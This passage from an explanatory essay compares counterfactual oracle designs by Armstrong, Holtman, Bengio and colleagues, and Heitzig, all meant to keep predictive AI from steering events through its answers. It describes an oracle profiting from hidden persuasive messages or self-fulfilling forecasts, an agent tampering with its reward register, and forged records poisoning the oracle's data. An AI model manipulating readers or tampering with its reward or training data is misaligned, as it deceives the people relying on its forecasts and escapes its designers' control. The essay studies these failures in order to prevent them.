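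But the recorder now works from an outcome that the answer has influenced, and it has to remove that influence exactly. If it assumes that the company gains 50% of the forecast instead of 60%, the unread profit it calculates rises by a seventh of the forecast. The oracle's best forecast is then 7 instead of 6. If the recorder fails to allow for a persuasive message hidden in the answer, it counts the message's effect as part of the company's own performance, and the oracle can gain by including the message. This would be worse than a leaky switch, because the fault would operate in every episode. Instead of an event that the oracle cannot influence, the design needs a causal model that accounts for every effect of the answer.

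*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a proof that a model trained only on what happened cannot by itself determine what a different action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance. Its method takes the model's prediction for the other action and adds the difference between the real outcome and the model's prediction of it. For the company, the model would predict a profit of 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The real profit of 8.5 is 0.7 higher, and adding 0.7 to the predicted unread profit of 6 gives an estimate of 6.7. The true figure is 7. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that changing the action shifts the outcome by the same amount in every event, whereas this company keeps only 70% of its good luck when people read a forecast.

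### Choosing an answer for a world of blank screens

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle design that never scores real outcomes. The oracle has one diagram of the real world, in which it learns (the "learning world"), and another of an imaginary world, in which it chooses its answer (the "planning world"). In the worked design, every question is about the world two time steps ahead.

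1. The system keeps a record of each state of the world it has observed, the text it displayed, and the state that followed.
2. A learning system turns this record into a prediction function, L, which takes a state and a displayed text and gives probabilities for the next state.
3. When Alice asks a question, the system builds a planning world. This starts from the present state and uses L to predict the next two steps, but with a blank screen in place of the answer.
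4. The system compares possible answers with the predicted outcome and picks the one with the highest expected quality.
5. It displays that answer on the real screen.

If squared error measures quality, the chosen answer is

o = E_L(F | s, blank screen),

the expected value of F according to L, starting from the present state s. In the planning world an arrow leads from the answer to the quality score and to nothing else. An answer that would persuade every investor in the real world has no effect on the modelled investors, because they see a blank screen. The system therefore gains nothing from persuasion, and it needs no bonus to make it indifferent to erasure.

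One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system might notice that it could make its real forecasts come true, and start pursuing that instead. Holtman answers a similar objection about an agent with a stop button by saying that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the real system simply carries out whatever that agent would do. This is a good answer for a program built from these parts, but it's less reassuring for a neural network trained as a whole, which may have no separate planning world to edit. Holtman notes that in theory one could train such a system by rewarding it for copying the planner's choices, though the training might take impractically long.

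The edit also has to change something the model uses to predict the investors' behaviour. Suppose the oracle has always displayed the forecast it calculated from the company's accounts. A model could then predict the investors' behaviour accurately without using the displayed text, by working out from the same accounts what the forecast must have been. Replacing the text with a blank screen would not change its predictions. The modelled investors would still react to a forecast of 6, and the oracle would announce 7.8.

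Holtman describes two models with this fault. In one, a simulation of the computer determines what the modelled screen shows. The other just looks up what followed each past state. Both can fit the record perfectly. Holtman argues that a preference for simpler models will usually rule them out, especially if the record contains some random actions. Even then, the variable that the designers edit has to cover every way people learn the answer. If the staff also get a printed copy, they can still read the answer in a model where the screen is blank.

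### Conditioning on an erasure

In his 2019 post on sequence predictors, Armstrong describes a version that needs no reward. The oracle sees a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever an erasure happens, a special message, e, appears in the series, and the oracle always predicts as if e had just appeared. If h is the history so far and nothing leaks, the probability of each next observation satisfies

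P(next observation | h, e, o) = P(next observation | h, e, o′)

for any two predictions o and o′. Armstrong adds that an oracle with a causal model of the world doesn't need the message, because it can condition on the erasure itself.

Conditioning on a blank screen can give a different answer from editing one into the model. In the example of the machine whose screen goes blank only in a power cut, the power cut also reduces the company's profit from 6 to 1. An oracle that conditions on a blank screen infers that the power has failed and forecasts 1. Holtman's oracle changes the screen in its model but leaves the power on, so it forecasts 6, which is what Alice wanted. This works only if the model represents the power cut as the cause of both the blank screen and the lower profit. If the model instead represents the blank screen as the cause of the lower profit, Holtman's oracle would also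 forecast 1.

Armstrong also gives a formula for an AI that should ignore one route by which its actions affect the world. For an oracle, the banned route is people reading the prediction. Let b stand for what people have read, and let â be a default action, such as displaying nothing. The AI picks the o that maximises

Σ_β P(b = β | â, h) · E[S(F, o) | b = β, o, h].

The first factor sets what people have read as if the AI had taken the default action, while the second scores the prediction the AI actually made. If displaying nothing guarantees that nobody reads anything, the sum reduces to one term, the expected score of o when nobody has read it.

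Armstrong has to assume that anything people might have read under the default action is also possible under every other action. For the oracle, this means every answer must have some chance of going unread. If the oracle always displays its answers and people always read them, that chance is zero and the expected score is undefined. Under this formula, the oracle can't increase its reward by causing an erasure, but erasure must still be possible.

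### A model that has seen only read answers

Holtman acknowledges that blank screens never occur naturally in the oracle's record. The model nevertheless has to predict what follows them.

Suppose the oracle has published many forecasts for one company, some of 6 and some of 7.8, and people read them all. Profits averaged 7.8 after forecasts of 6 and 8.88 after forecasts of 7.8, so the model correctly learns that the company earns 4.2 plus 60% of the published forecast. The table lists three ideas about what investors would do without a forecast.

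| What the model assumes about a blank screen | Profit after a published 6 | Profit after a published 7.8 | Predicted unread profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company carries on as it would with no oracle | 7.8 | 8.88 | 6 |
| Investors react as they would to a forecast of 0 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 4.2 |
| Investors work out the self-fulfilling forecast for themselves | 7.8 | 8.88 | 10.5 |

All three ideas fit the record equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right. The model can predict how investors react to any published number, but not how they react when no number is published. An oracle that happened to learn the third idea would announce the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though it has no motive to make its forecasts come true.

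If Alice withheld 1% of 10,000 answers at random, the profits for those 100 unread answers would average about 6, give or take 0.1, which would rule out the other two ideas. Holtman interprets these real erasures as a type of exploration, the random actions many learning systems take to learn about situations they would otherwise never see.

The erasures have to be random, because days when the screen is blank for some other reason tend to differ from ordinary days. Suppose a bank's staff withhold 1% of the forecasts, choosing days when they think the forecast doesn't matter, and a run follows on 20% of those days. The record doesn't show what would have happened on the other 99% of days if the forecast had gone unread. Without further assumptions, the overall chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast could be anything from 0.2% to 99.2%. If the days had been chosen at random, the best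 estimate would be 20%.

This difficulty also arises outside oracles. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* explains that observations alone cannot in general determine what an intervention would do, and that when data and assumptions don't determine the answer, researchers can only calculate bounds on it. *WhatIf* (2026), which is about robots, mentions research on records in which the actions are correlated with something the learner can't see. The bank's record is like this if the staff knew which days were quiet.

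Holtman suggests a way to learn about unread answers without withholding any. Past days on which people asked a different question, and got an answer that told them nothing about today's question, show how people behave without the forecast. This is sensible for routine questions that people ask on a fixed schedule. But if investors ask about a company's profit only when they have heard rumours, the days on which they asked about something else were probably calmer. A random draw also withholds some answers on days with rumours.

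Records of companies from before the oracle existed, when investors had no forecast to read, are another source. They become less useful with time, because investors who have relied on an oracle for ten years may react to a blank screen quite differently from investors who had never heard of one.

### Keeping a real draw for the data

Alice could combine the two approaches by having the oracle choose its answers in Holtman's planning world and occasionally withholding an answer at random so that the model can learn. The oracle would then have no incentive to change the chance of erasure, because its choice of answer would depend only on the quality score in the planning world. The fixed-chance condition would no longer be needed to keep its incentives safe.

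A faulty draw could still make a planning oracle inaccurate. With the wiring fault described earlier, an even answer could go unread only if the company got its loan (average profit 6), and an odd answer only if it didn't (average profit 3). A planning oracle has no preference for the more predictable world, but if it learns only from the erased episodes, its first answer decides what it learns. If it starts with 4, it sees only companies with loans, learns to answer 6, and stays there. If it starts with 5, it ends up at 3, although the correct average is 4.5.

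### Later versions

Holtman specifies the oracle but reports no experiment on it. The most similar recent systems work with physical objects. The model in *WhatIf*, for example, infers a block's mass and friction from how it moved when a robot arm touched it, then compares what other actions would have done to the same block. A twin network needs this kind of inference, but investors are much harder to model than blocks.

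*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), part of the programme on "Scientist AIs" that predict and never act, proposes asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It notes that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the assumption has zero probability, so the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, it suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm. This check could stop a dangerous answer, but it wouldn't make an arbitrary one accurate.

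*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a Predictor that is allowed to forecast what happens after people read its answer. The Predictor treats a published answer as a value that someone sets from outside, and predicts the consequences of each possible value. If several answers would each come true once published, separate, auditable code chooses between them.

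This design guards against manipulation by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset that predates its published answers. The Predictor considers only causal models in which those answers cannot affect which records the dataset contains. Developers also must not choose between versions of the Predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out, since that would favour versions that steer events. Events after publication then cannot improve the Predictor's standing in training, so training does not directly favour manipulation.

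The first Predictor built this way would have the opposite gap in its data from Holtman's oracle. Nobody would have read any of its answers when the dataset closed, so the data would cover the world without its forecasts better than the world with them. Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include the consequences of earlier answers, so the gap would gradually reverse. Their paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system, but no finished algorithm for turning raw sources into suitable data.

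Heitzig also wants the oracle to predict what happens after people read the answer, but his method starts from the reaction to an empty report, which he treats as a refusal to answer. Every set of values that meets his standard of self-consistency contains this baseline. For Armstrong's company, Heitzig's rule for intervals would give a range from 6, the unread forecast, to 10.5 if investors' reaction to a range always stayed within the span of their reactions to the numbers in it. He lists estimating reactions to reports the oracle didn't make as an open problem, because only the report it made is followed by an outcome. Withholding a few answers at random would supply data for the baseline, but only if people reacted to a withheld answer as they would to a refusal.

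### What still needs protection

If the erasure happens only in the model, the recorder's final reward is no longer a target, but the answer now depends on the stored record and on the model that the system learns from it. The records of unread answers are especially vulnerable to tampering because there are so few. Suppose a record of 10,000 episodes includes 100 unread answers with an average profit of 6, and somebody adds ten forged ones, each showing a profit of 20. The average rises to 7.27, although the forgeries make up only about 0.1% of the whole record. Someone who altered the model itself could change every later answer. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to bring about a particular effect, but they don't analyse how to prevent such attacks.

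The code that inserts the blank screen and the system's estimate of the present state need the same protection. Without the blank screen, the system would look for answers that come true once people read them. Holtman points out that misleading sensor readings could make an AI start its planning world with objects in the wrong places, and false accounts would have the same effect on a profit forecast.

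Holtman also worries that agents with moving parts might tamper with their own computers. A machine rewarded for making paperclips might, in its planning world, find it easier to change the register that counts them than to make more. Holtman proposes capping the reward and surrounding the computer with alarms. The oracle has much less reason to tamper, because in its planning world an answer can't move anything or change any register.

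The argument assumes that the learning system only tries to predict the world accurately. Choosing between versions by how well their published forecasts turned out would undermine that assumption here too, and the planning world does not prevent this. Developers would have to test each version on records that its answers could not have influenced, such as those from before its release or from episodes in which its answers were randomly withheld.
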